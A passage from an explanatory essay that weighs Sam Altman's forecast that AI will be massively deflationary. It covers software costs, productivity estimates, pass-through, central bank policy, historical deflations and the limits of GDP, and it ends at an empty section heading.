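Companies have a stronger reason to replace products they buy, because their software bills are larger. Whether replacing a product saves money depends mostly on maintenance. Suppose a firm pays $12,000 a year for a program and can build its own with $1,000 of inference and one week of an engineer's time. At the pay rate used for Bun, building it costs about $5,100. If the engineer then spends a day a month on repairs and updates, that adds about $11,200 a year, and keeping the subscription would have been better. If maintenance takes only a day every three months, it costs about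 $3,700 a year, and the firm saves money in the first year.

AI may reduce that work too. Gergely suggests that one engineer could maintain vinext part-time, where Cloudflare would once have needed a team. If the same proves true elsewhere, software companies may have to cut prices even for customers who never build their own software, because those customers could credibly threaten to build it.

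### Has cheaper code made software cheaper?

*The State of AI and Software Engineering* (Aslanyan, 2026) reports that the cost of producing a line of working code fell faster between 2024 and 2026 than ever before. But writing code is only part of what a software company's customers pay for. If it accounts for $20 of a $100 subscription and becomes 90 percent cheaper, passing on the entire saving would lower the price only to $82.

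Much of the remaining $80 pays for things that AI coding doesn't remove and may increase. More code means more to secure. Since the Bun translation, Sumner's team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up automated tests that run around the clock. People review the fixes Claude proposes. Customers also want someone to call when the program fails and someone to hold responsible if, say, a payroll system deducts the wrong tax. A company that builds its own payroll system takes on that risk.

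The fall in software shares in 2026 is weak evidence that customers are paying less. Shares fall when investors expect lower profits, which could result from price cuts, lost customers or higher AI bills.

Cheap copying can still lower prices, sometimes for a product other than the one copied. Next.js is free, and Vercel makes its money largely by hosting sites built with it. Gergely argues that Cloudflare can now host those sites for less, without having paid to develop Next.js. Software companies may respond by making their products harder to copy. Gergely points to the database SQLite, whose developers publish its code but keep their most thorough tests private. Without those tests, an AI agent would find it much harder to confirm that its copy works.

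The cost of finding customers may be the hardest to reduce because, as Altman acknowledged, human attention stays scarce. He said the founders he knew at the start-up investor Y Combinator had always expected building a product to be the hard part, but getting anyone to care about it was harder. He advised founders to look for lasting advantages, such as products that customers are reluctant to leave and network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join. Those advantages also let a company keep its prices well above its costs, so founders who gain them will slow the fall in prices that he predicts.

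## How far would cheaper AI work lower other prices?

Software is a small part of what most households buy, so cheaper code alone would barely change the cost of living. Altman's forecast depends on AI also reducing the cost of making and selling everything else.

Part of the price of a $100 pair of shoes pays for work that people do at computers, such as designing the shoe, ordering leather, keeping accounts and answering complaints. Suppose this work accounts for $20 of the price across the manufacturer, the shipper and the shop. AI lowers the price of the shoes only if these companies use it for this work, it does the work for less, and they charge less instead of keeping the savings.

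The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the whole economy:

> fall in the price level ≈ share of costs that AI can do × share of that work where companies adopt it × saving on that work × pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a fall in a firm's costs that reaches its customers as lower prices.

Suppose AI can do work that makes up 20 percent of all costs. Companies use it for half of that work, which halves the cost of that portion, and they pass on the whole saving. The price level falls by 20% × 50% × 50% × 100%, or 5 percent, and the $100 shoes cost $95. If the change takes five years, it lowers inflation by about 1 percentage point a year. Inflation that would have been 3 percent is 2 percent instead, which is disinflation. After five years, inflation returns to 3 percent unless AI is lowering the cost of more work by then.

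The formula assumes that cheaper AI work doesn't affect wages or other input prices. People may receive part of the gain as higher pay instead of lower prices, and the central bank has a large influence on how much.

### What deflation would require

To hold prices flat for five years against 3 percent inflation, AI would have to make them 14 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. That could happen if AI could do work that makes up 40 percent of costs, companies used it for 70 percent of that work, and it halved the cost of the work it took over, with all the savings passed on to customers. For prices to fall by 2 percent a year, AI would have to make them about 22 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. It would be enough if AI could do work that makes up 50 percent of costs, companies used it for 75 percent of that work, and it cut the cost by 60 percent, again with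 all the savings passed on.

The scenario in Altman's 2021 essay, where everything halves in price every two years, would require a far larger fall of 82 percent over five years. Even if AI could do the work behind 90 percent of all costs, companies used it for 90 percent of that work, and it cut the cost of the work it did by 90 percent, prices would fall by only 73 percent.

There is also a limit to how much falling token prices can lower other prices. In the shoe example, the price would fall by only $20 even if AI were free and every company used it for everything it could do. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it and $1 when AI does it. Switching to AI saves 90 percent, and if AI then becomes 100 times cheaper, the saving rises only to 99.9 percent. The steep fall in the cost of computation therefore matters mostly because it makes AI worth using for more kinds of work, including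 work that takes thousands of attempts.

### How much work can AI do, and how much does it save?

Economists use almost the same multiplication to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. If a shoemaker needs 3 percent less of both to make the same shoes, its costs fall by 3 percent. Estimates of the productivity gain are therefore also rough estimates of how far prices could fall if businesses passed all their savings on to customers.

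*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving on one task affects the whole economy in proportion to that task's share of total costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with more optimistic inputs and got a result ten times as high. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two and, since November, has included the newest estimates, from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. That paper, which Anthropic published through its research institute, presents three scenarios for 2030 with no indication of how likely each one is.

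| Estimate | Share of costs AI can do | Adoption | Saving | Productivity gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 11% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 34% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 18% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51% |
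| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.1% |

The share of costs in the table is the share of tasks AI can affect multiplied by labor's share of income. The gains in the last three rows are larger than the product of the percentages because Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale.

Acemoglu's 27 percent saving looks low compared with the translation of Bun, where AI cut the estimated cost by nearly two-thirds. But Bun had tests to catch mistakes, and most office work has nothing like them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that he leaves out research and development, which may be the most important way AI affects the economy.

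All of these estimates are below 3 percent a year, so against 3 percent inflation they imply disinflation on average. The extreme scenario might still produce a short period of deflation. It implies costs about 12 percent lower by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of AI's effect comes after 2027. If costs fell that much in two or three years, the drop would more than offset 3 percent inflation during that period. By 2030, AI would be doing almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

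GDP is 32 percent larger in the paper's extreme scenario, but this figure is a poor guide to prices. Much of the extra output comes from adding machines and data centers, which cost money.

### Why adoption is slow

Most American companies use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November. They finished most of their analysis in June, when adoption was growing quickly, so their findings may already be somewhat out of date. But the effect on prices depends on how much of the work AI does, and surveys that count the companies using it overstate that. A law firm that pays for a chatbot counts as a user even if it still reviews 98 of every 100 contracts by hand.

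In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong to expect GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly when it came out in 2023, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) ("We overestimated how fast AI would change the world"). He said the economy had a great deal of inertia because people keep buying from the same companies and want tools that work in familiar ways. He thought that everyone, himself included, had been too aggressive about timelines.

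Altman himself still works much as he has for 20 years. Although he has Codex, he clicks through his email, copies and pastes between chat programs and keeps to-do lists. He blamed this partly on the product, comparing today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone. He was also somewhat glad of the delay because he thought it would make the transition smoother.

Inertia needn't reduce the total effect on prices, but it spreads the effect over more years. The 5 percent fall in the illustration would lower inflation by 1 percentage point a year over five years, but by only a quarter of a point a year over 20, which few shoppers would notice among other price changes. Altman's August admission therefore weakens his January claim that things would get cheaper quickly, though he didn't withdraw that claim.

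### Do companies pass the savings on?

If many companies sell similar shoes and AI saves each of them $5 a pair, one can win customers by charging $3 less. The others have to follow, and the price keeps falling until customers get most of the $5. Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition of this kind, so their results already include full pass-through of savings to customers.

A company without competitors passes on less of any cost saving. For example, suppose nobody would buy a patented device at $100, but each $1 off the price would attract one more buyer. If the device costs $60 to make, the most profitable price is $80. If AI cuts the cost to $40, the most profitable price is $70, so customers get half of the saving. The share depends on how buyers respond to price.

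Each business in a supply chain can also keep part of a saving. If a manufacturer passes on 80 percent of a $10 saving, and the shop passes on 80 percent of what it receives, the customer pays $6.40 less. The AI companies could keep some of the saving too, although competition among them makes that harder.

The effect on prices also depends on which costs AI reduces. A shoe company designs a model once, however many pairs it sells. Cheaper design raises its profit but doesn't change the most profitable price for the shoes. Prices fall later, if lower start-up costs attract new competitors. Much of the work AI does best, including writing software, is a one-time cost, so the savings may take years to lower prices.

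Altman expects AI to increase competition. In October 2025, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that "margins are going to go dramatically down on most goods and services" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). They were discussing hotel bookings, and Cowen had suggested that someone might use a clever AI to choose a hotel, then have a simpler one book it wherever the commission was lowest. If AI agents compare prices this thoroughly for everyone, prices could fall by more than costs, because companies' profit margins would shrink too.

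This is plausible for standard products that are easy to compare. But margins can only shrink so far, so this too would lower prices once rather than every year.

### Cost disease and weak links

Even if AI is widely adopted and businesses pass on all their savings to customers, overall prices tend to fall more slowly over time. Suppose a household spends $500 a month on things AI can make cheaper and $500 on things it can't, and always buys the same amounts. When the first group halves in price, the household's total bill drops from $1,000 to $750, or by 25 percent. A second halving lowers the bill by 17 percent, and a third by 10 percent, to $562.50. By then, the things AI can't make cheaper take up 89 percent of the household's spending. If the first group halves in price again over the next two years, the household saves another $31 a month. But if the price of everything else rises by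 4 percent a year over the same period, the household pays $41 a month more for those things, so its total bill goes up.

Rising wages can also make some services more expensive relative to other things. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did a century earlier, yet the players' pay has to rise with everyone else's or they will find other work. Live music therefore becomes more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted wages of workers outside cognitive occupations, such as electricians, end up 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI, even after many former office workers have moved into those jobs. Rewiring a house would then become more expensive compared with most other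 things.

Something similar happens within a single product. AI might design a shoe in seconds, but somebody still has to stitch and deliver it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links because they limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. In his example, a computer can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up only when AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He expects modest growth effects even though he fully accepts, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses, that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

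Jones and Christopher Tonetti tested the idea against American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of tasks. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But each newly automated task brings the economy closer to the limits set by the tasks not yet automated. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result from Jones and Tonetti that AI would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Spread over 14 years, that is about 0.3 percent a year, too little to cause deflation. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, which treat tasks as weak links too,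 so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

### Housing, health care and education

Altman's January exception was building houses in San Francisco, which sounds like a local problem of planning rules. Three months earlier, he had been more pessimistic about housing. When Cowen asked how long AI would take to make rents or homes cheaper, Altman disputed the idea that land was the obstacle but said there were many other problems AI couldn't solve soon. He added that odd indirect effects might make homes much cheaper, but that AI had no "direct attack" on the problem.

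Where rules limit the number of homes, prices depend mostly on what buyers can pay. If robots halved construction costs there, owners of land with permission to build would probably gain more than buyers or tenants. Any rise in incomes from AI would also push up home prices there. If housing takes a third of a household's spending and its price rises by 3 percent a year, other prices have to fall by an average of 1.5 percent a year to keep the total bill flat.

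Cowen and Altman disagreed about health care spending. Cowen expected it to rise a lot, because people would live longer and have new treatments to buy. Altman bet that it would fall "a bit", as cures or cheap treatments replaced expensive long-term care that doesn't work very well. He expected savings from drugs, devices and the delivery of care.

Radiology so far supports Cowen. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026), Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, points out that AI let radiologists get through many more scans and hospitals wanted more radiologists, although people once expected AI to make them useless. But if a scan costs half as much and doctors order three times as many, a country spends more on scans even though their price has fallen. Cowen could therefore be right about health spending without proving Altman wrong about deflation.

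Cowen asked Altman what would happen to the financial return on a degree from a good state university, and Altman guessed that it would fall slightly faster than it had over the past decade. They didn't discuss tuition. An AI tutor can make learning cheap, but students also pay for a qualification that employers recognize, and AI doesn't make that cheaper. A lower return might eventually force colleges to cut their prices. Altman thought the whole model of higher education should change but said he didn't know what should replace it.

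He was more confident about food, and said he would be "very disappointed" if it wasn't cheaper within a decade. He also expected status goods to become more expensive. His October answers describe some large categories getting moderately cheaper over many years while housing stays expensive. That is hard to reconcile with "massively deflationary" unless other prices fall enough to make up the difference.

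### Could robots and AI-driven science make up the difference?

In January Altman was counting on robotics. He had described to Cowen robots that build other robots and chips that design the next generation of chips. He has also said that discovering new science is the most important thing AI will do. If he is right, nurses' work, construction and drug development will stop being weak links, and the estimates above are too low.

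Korinek and colleagues can't rule this out. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They include AI's effect on research but find it small. In their model, society spends a fairly steady share of GDP on research, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 5 percent. That raises the growth of ideas from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

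The reasoning holds if AI only enlarges research budgets, but AI might also change how research works. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, and call their figure a likely lower bound. Carollo and colleagues say AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the use of AI to study proteins. Prices respond much later, because a promising molecule still has to go through trials and then into production. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews earlier models in which AI generates ideas but the hardest parts of the economy to improve still hold back growth.

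The main disagreement is about how soon AI can take over those parts. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent, on the assumption that AI will automate the bottlenecks sooner. Robots may well overcome the weak links eventually, but there is little sign of it yet. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American manufacturing, where robots ought to help early, rose at an annual rate of just 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

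### What the productivity statistics show

In American businesses outside farming, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter. Unit labor costs, which are what companies pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, which implies that hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent. If unit labor costs kept falling, companies could cut prices without earning less, so this is one of the more useful statistics for judging Altman's forecast. But quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

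That is still better than the 1.5 percent a year of the 2010s. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* reported that productivity growth had averaged about 2.4 percent over three years, but the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, said that economists struggled to link it to AI investment and that companies reported not having seen the gains yet. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that more executives have since begun to credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an obvious reason to do so after spending heavily on it.

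Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. In July the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, told Feng that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total. Total growth over that period was roughly 14 percent, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of it. Mihov, who spoke before the strong third quarter, was more skeptical. Discussing Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh's hopes for AI, he said he saw no "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025 and something worse in early 2026.

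Furman's forecast is close to the illustration at the start of this section. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. If pay grew no faster than before, the extra percentage point would lower inflation by about the same amount. Furman says most companies have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it and have gained little so far. Perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and made large gains. He expects the others to catch up, and thinks productivity would keep rising even if AI models stopped improving today, because companies use only a fraction of what the models can already do.

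## Can the whole price level fall, and would money be worth more?

When companies learn to make more with the same number of workers, the benefit can reach people through lower prices or higher pay. A worker whose pay stays flat while prices fall 3 percent can buy about 3 percent more, and so can a worker who gets a 5 percent raise while prices rise 2 percent. But money gains value only if prices fall. The central bank largely determines whether the benefit comes as lower prices or higher pay, though AI may determine its size.

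### Output, spending and prices

Economists often begin with an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

> money × velocity = price level × output

Velocity is how many times a year the average dollar changes hands. Both sides of the equation equal total spending.

Suppose an economy has $200 of money and each dollar changes hands five times a year. People spend $1,000 a year, which buys 100 units of goods at $10 each. Then AI enables companies to make 105 units. If people still spend $1,000, the average price falls nearly 5 percent, to $9.52. If spending grows to $1,071, the price rises 2 percent, to $10.20. AI raises output by the same amount in both cases, so a calculation that predicts lower prices from lower costs alone is incomplete because it leaves out total spending.

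Spending can push prices up even while productivity grows, as it did in the United States after the Second World War. *Less Than Zero*, by the economist George Selgin (1997), cites an estimate that American total factor productivity grew by 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1976. If prices had fallen as fast as productivity rose, they would have roughly halved. Instead they nearly tripled, because spending grew much faster than output.

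### What a central bank would do

The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent a year. Suppose inflation is at 2 percent and AI pushes it down to zero. The Fed then cuts the short-term interest rate it controls. Mortgages and business loans get cheaper, so people buy more homes and companies build more. Employers have to compete harder for workers, and pay goes up. That raises the price of anything that still takes a lot of human work. The Fed keeps policy loose until average inflation is back at 2 percent. (Whether it should cut rates in advance, because of what AI might do later, is a separate dispute.)

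AI would make some things much cheaper than others. Suppose the products it affects make up 40 percent of spending and fall in price by 5 percent a year. For overall inflation to average 2 percent, the price of everything else would have to rise by about 6.7 percent a year. Altman would be right that many things were getting radically cheaper, but the prices of things like haircuts and rent would rise quickly. After ten years of 2 percent inflation, a $100 bill would buy about 18 percent less.

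Selgin would rather let prices fall. Under his "productivity norm," the central bank would let total spending grow only about as fast as the supply of labor, or of labor and capital. Prices would then fall when productivity improved and rise after a war or a failed harvest. Selgin says that as late as the early 1930s, this idea had at least as much support among well-known economists as a constant price level did. It has much less now. CEI's *Retro Review* (2022), a free-market think tank's reappraisal of the book, noted that many critics who found the 2 percent target too loose wanted zero inflation, and that Selgin went further by favoring letting prices fall.

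Even his rule would produce only gentle deflation at the rates of productivity growth most economists expect. If output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year, as Jason Furman forecasts, and hourly pay stayed flat, prices would fall by about 2.4 percent a year and take nearly 30 years to halve, compared with two years in Altman's 2021 essay. A productivity norm also doesn't have to mean deflation. The economist Scott Sumner points out in The Money Illusion's *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* that a central bank could aim for wages to grow by 2 percent a year, so that inflation would average about zero.

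### Could AI overwhelm the central bank?

Interest rates can't fall far below zero, because people would withdraw their deposits as cash if banks charged them much to hold the money. Once rates are near zero, a central bank can still create money and buy bonds with it. But if the sellers hold on to the money, velocity drops and spending barely grows. The Bank of Japan ran into this problem in the late 1990s. Over the next 15 years or so, Japanese consumer prices fell by only a few percent in total, so the deflation wasn't massive even though the bank failed to stop it for years.

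Selgin argues that this limit should matter less when prices fall because of productivity. He imagines a machine that costs £10,000 and makes £500 worth of goods a year, a return of 5 percent. Loans also pay 5 percent, since otherwise investors would all prefer one or the other. If better designs raise the machine's physical output by 4 percent a year and prices fall by 4 percent a year, the machine still brings in £500 a year. But because that money buys more, the return after adjusting for prices is about 9 percent. Falling prices raise the real return on a 5 percent loan by the same amount, so its interest rate doesn't need to change, let alone go below zero.

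Selgin made the point more generally in the online journal Cato Unbound (2009). The neutral interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. He thought it would almost certainly never be lower than the rate of productivity growth, because people who expect to be richer want to borrow more and save less. If that's right, an AI boom would give central banks more room to cut rates.

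The 2010s make this look less certain. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5 percent a year, yet in 2019 Fed officials put the neutral rate at only about 0.5 percent. AI could raise or lower the neutral rate. Building data centers takes a lot of borrowing, which raises it. But if AI shifted income from workers to wealthy shareholders, who save more of their income, or if people saved more because they feared for their jobs, the rate would fall.

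Central banks can also be slow to respond. Statistics show a fall in prices only after it has happened, and a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI reduces costs by about 12 percent, mostly within a few years. Prices might well drop before the Fed had done enough to prevent it. The Fed might also choose to wait if officials expected the drop to be brief. But inflation would return once central banks caught up, so a slow response can explain a year or two of deflation but not permanent deflation.

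Faster growth in spending could offset even a very large increase in output. If spending stayed flat, output would have to grow by 41 percent a year for prices to halve every two years. With output growing that fast, the central bank would need spending to grow by about 44 percent a year to keep inflation at 2 percent. Spending in Turkey grew even faster than that in 2022 and 2023, when inflation there was very high. If low interest rates weren't enough, a government could send newly created money to every household. The harder problem would be getting the amount right. If spending grew by 44 percent and output by 55 percent, prices would fall by 7 percent.

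Deflation lasts only if output grows faster than spending year after year. That could happen if a central bank were stuck at zero interest rates and the government refused to help raise spending. It could also happen if a country adopted Selgin's rule, or a money whose supply couldn't keep up with the economy. AI could make deflation more likely in each case, but governments or central banks would also have to allow it.

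### Falling prices in the nineteenth century

Tangermann objected in January that money gaining value would be "an inversion of virtually every economic system in history", because nearly all of them have been inflationary. This fairly describes rich countries since the Second World War but is wrong about the late nineteenth century.

British wholesale prices fell by close to a third between 1873 and 1896, or about 1.7 percent a year. According to the figures Selgin uses, the average consumer was considerably better off by the end. In those figures, average income in money terms slipped a little until 1879 and then rose gradually for 17 years. Adjusted for prices, it held steady in the bad years and rose in the others. Studies of the United States, Germany, France and Italy found stronger growth still. Many people in Britain at the time thought they were living through a terrible depression,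 and historians long agreed, although the statistician Robert Giffen argued as early as 1877 that the facts were "entirely the other way".

Selgin was arguing for falling prices, so he had reason to favor this reading. Michael Bordo, John Landon-Lane and Angela Redish reached a similar conclusion by a different method, which NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* summarizes. Their statistical model separated the effects of better production, changes in the money supply and other changes in demand in the United States, Britain and Germany. They found that better production and a shortage of money had both pushed prices down, but that the shortage had done little damage to output. They judged the deflation mostly good, or at worst neutral.

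All three countries were on the gold standard, under which people could exchange paper money for a fixed amount of gold. The money supply depended on how much gold there was, and central banks rarely tried to stimulate the economy, so output could outgrow spending for decades.

So Tangermann is wrong about history but has a good point about the present. An economy can grow while prices fall, but none of these countries had a central bank trying to hit 2 percent inflation. A fall of 1.7 percent a year is also very mild compared with what Altman forecasts.

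People who lived through the deflation disliked it anyway. Bordo and his co-authors think this was largely because people hadn't expected it. American farmers also believed that the price of their crops was falling faster than the price of the manufactured goods they bought. A farmer who had borrowed to buy land owed the same number of dollars every year while earning fewer. A freelance translator with a mortgage could end up in the same position today if AI cut the price of a translation by 80 percent and the price of groceries by 5 percent. Bordo and his co-authors expected deflation to be just as unpopular if it returned.

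### When falling prices do harm

Bordo and his co-authors call deflation good when the supply of goods grows faster than demand, and bad when demand falls faster than any growth in supply. Suppose people in the example economy become frightened and cut their spending from $1,000 to $800. Companies then make only 90 units and sell them for $8.89 each. A dollar buys 12.5 percent more than before, but there is less to buy, and the workers who made the other ten units have lost their jobs.

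In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher explained how this kind of deflation can make itself worse. Take a shopkeeper who owes $100,000 and whose sales have nearly stopped. The shopkeeper sells off stock at a discount and repays $10,000. If thousands of others do the same, prices might fall by 20 percent. The remaining $90,000 is then worth as much as $112,500 was before, so the shopkeeper is deeper in debt in real terms despite the payment. The shopkeeper cuts back again, which costs other businesses their sales. Some go bankrupt, and the banks that lent to them get into trouble. Fisher called this debt deflation and used it to explain the Great Depression.

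The fullest test of deflation's harm comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In *The costs of deflations*, Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015) compared economic growth and price changes over 140 years in up to 38 economies. They found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and most of it came from the Great Depression. They found no evidence so far for the effect Fisher's theory predicts, that high debt makes falling consumer prices more harmful. Falling property prices did much more damage, especially where private debt was high. The investment strategist Mulhern concludes that falling asset prices and the financial stress that followed led to the Depression.

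This is good evidence against treating every fall in the price level as a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about a very large fall. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the link is clearest in that episode. If Altman is right about "massively", the speed of the fall may be closer to that of the Depression than to the gentle deflation of the 1880s, though the cause would be different.

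The finding about property also changes how we should see Altman's exception for housing. In his 2021 essay, he hoped that homes would halve in price every two years along with everything else. After two years, a family that had bought a $400,000 home with a $320,000 mortgage would have a $200,000 home and owe over $100,000 more than it was worth. The family couldn't afford to move, and the bank would lose heavily if the family stopped paying. Cheap housing would greatly help people who hadn't bought yet, but the evidence from Borio and colleagues suggests that a sudden collapse in home prices is the most dangerous way to get it.

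AI could also cause the bad kind of deflation. If it displaced workers faster than they found new jobs, those workers would spend less even as companies could produce more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, observed that Altman's March remarks echoed a widely shared essay by Citrini Research, which warned of spiraling deflation and economic chaos within 18 months. Altman was more hopeful, saying he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", but he did expect the next few years to be "a painful adjustment". Good and bad deflation can also arrive together, so one would have to look at output and employment as well as prices to tell whether Altman's forecast or Citrini's was coming true.

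### Who gains when money buys more?

If prices fell by 3 percent a year for ten years, $10,000 in cash would then buy what about $13,600 buys today. Pensioners with a fixed monthly payment would also gain, and so would anyone who had lent money at a fixed rate.

Borrowers have the opposite problem, because a 26 percent fall in prices over those ten years raises the real value of a fixed debt by about 36 percent. Whether this hurts them depends on what happens to their pay. For example, a household might earn $5,000 a month and pay $1,000 of it on a fixed-rate loan.

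| | Today | After ten years, pay unchanged | After ten years, pay down 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,687 |
| Loan payment | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment as a share of pay | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| What the rest buys, at today's prices | $4,000 | $5,424 | $3,644 |

If pay holds steady, loan payments take the same share of it as before, and the household can buy far more with what remains. If pay falls along with prices, the household's real pay is unchanged, but loan payments take a larger share of it, so the household is worse off.

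Samuel Bailey, an English writer on economics, made much the same distinction in 1837, in a passage Selgin retells. One person lends another £100 for a year, and prices unexpectedly halve. If they halved because spending collapsed, the lender gains at the borrower's expense. If they halved because everyone became twice as productive, the lender still gains, but the borrower is no poorer than before because he can produce the same goods with half the effort.

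Borrowers do lose something when prices fall, because inflation no longer shrinks the real value of their old debts. Suppose the household in the table had the same growth in real pay, but through raises of 5 percent a year with inflation at 2 percent. After ten years it would earn about $8,100 a month, and the loan would take only 12 percent of that.

Selgin thinks lenders deserve a share of the gains from productivity. He argues that if borrowers and lenders had known the economy was about to improve, they would probably have agreed on a higher real interest rate, and that falling prices give lenders roughly that rate. John Maynard Keynes, by contrast, saw a social advantage in letting the burden of debt shrink. Selgin concedes that fairness alone can't settle the matter.

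His case also works best for an average borrower, whose income keeps up with the economy, and many borrowers aren't average. Higher national output per worker doesn't protect a programmer who loses a job to AI and takes one at half the pay, because the mortgage is still the same number of dollars.

### Could GDP fall while life gets better?

Altman said in March that GDP could go "down and down" while life improved, and in December that it might fall. Both times, he also questioned GDP as a measure. He told the BlackRock summit that the way people measure a productivity boom would have to change, according to Rev. 新浪财经 (2026), the financial news service of the Chinese portal Sina, reported that he said in December that GDP might be a terrible measure anyway.

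Suppose an economy makes 100 units that sell for $10 each, so its GDP is $1,000. Some years later it makes 150 units that sell for $5 each. Nominal GDP, which uses each year's own prices, has fallen 25 percent to $750. Real GDP, which uses the same prices for both years, has risen 50 percent, from $1,000 to $1,500 at the original price of $10. The growth rate given in news reports is nearly always that of real GDP, so nobody would need a new measure to see that this economy was doing well.

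But a fall in nominal GDP would make debts harder to repay. One person's spending is another's income, so total income in this economy has also dropped by a quarter. If households and companies owed $600, their debts have gone from 60 percent of income to 80 percent. A government that owed a year's GDP would now owe about 133 percent of GDP, without borrowing anything more. In the United States, nominal GDP last fell by a quarter during the Great Depression. Altman's forecast is harsher than Selgin's, because under Selgin's productivity norm prices fall but money incomes hold roughly steady. Altman is describing an economy in which spending shrinks too, which a central bank with a 2 percent inflation target would try hard to prevent.

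In a stronger version of the argument, real GDP misses the improvement as well. Say a woman pays an accountant $400 to do her taxes, and the next year AI does them equally well for $2 worth of tokens. If statisticians treated the two as the same service, they would record a price cut of 99.5 percent and no loss of output. In practice, they are more likely to record a drop in accounting revenue and a tiny increase in spending on AI, so measured output falls even though her taxes still get done.

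GDP has always left out most of what people do for themselves without pay. The economist Arthur Pigou observed about a century ago that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. AI could make this omission much larger by letting people do for themselves what they used to pay lawyers, tutors and designers to do.

Some of the improvements Altman hopes for would be even harder to see in the statistics. On the December podcast, he said future generations would find it hard to imagine being ill for five days after a party, or commuting three hours a day to dull work, according to AGI 2050's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026) ("Sam Altman's latest interview"), a translation on the Chinese news site ifeng. If colds disappeared and commutes got shorter, people would buy less cough medicine and gasoline. GDP would include the lost sales but not the extra healthy days or free evenings.

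Still, this is not enough to make total GDP go "down and down". The woman who saved $398 on her taxes will probably spend it on something else, and the accountant will probably find other work. Real GDP would shrink only if people took most of their gains as free time, or if many of those who lost their work never found more. Working hours in rich countries have already fallen a great deal since the nineteenth century, but real GDP has kept rising because output per hour grew faster than hours fell.

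The argument about free services also weakens the forecast of deflation, at least as official statistics would measure it. The CPI tracks the prices of things households pay for. When people stop hiring accountants, the index keeps tracking what the remaining accountants charge rather than recording a drop from $400 to $2. Those accountants may keep the complicated cases and raise their fees. Life could therefore become much cheaper in the way Altman describes while the measured price level kept rising by 2 percent a year.

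## What has AI done to prices so far?

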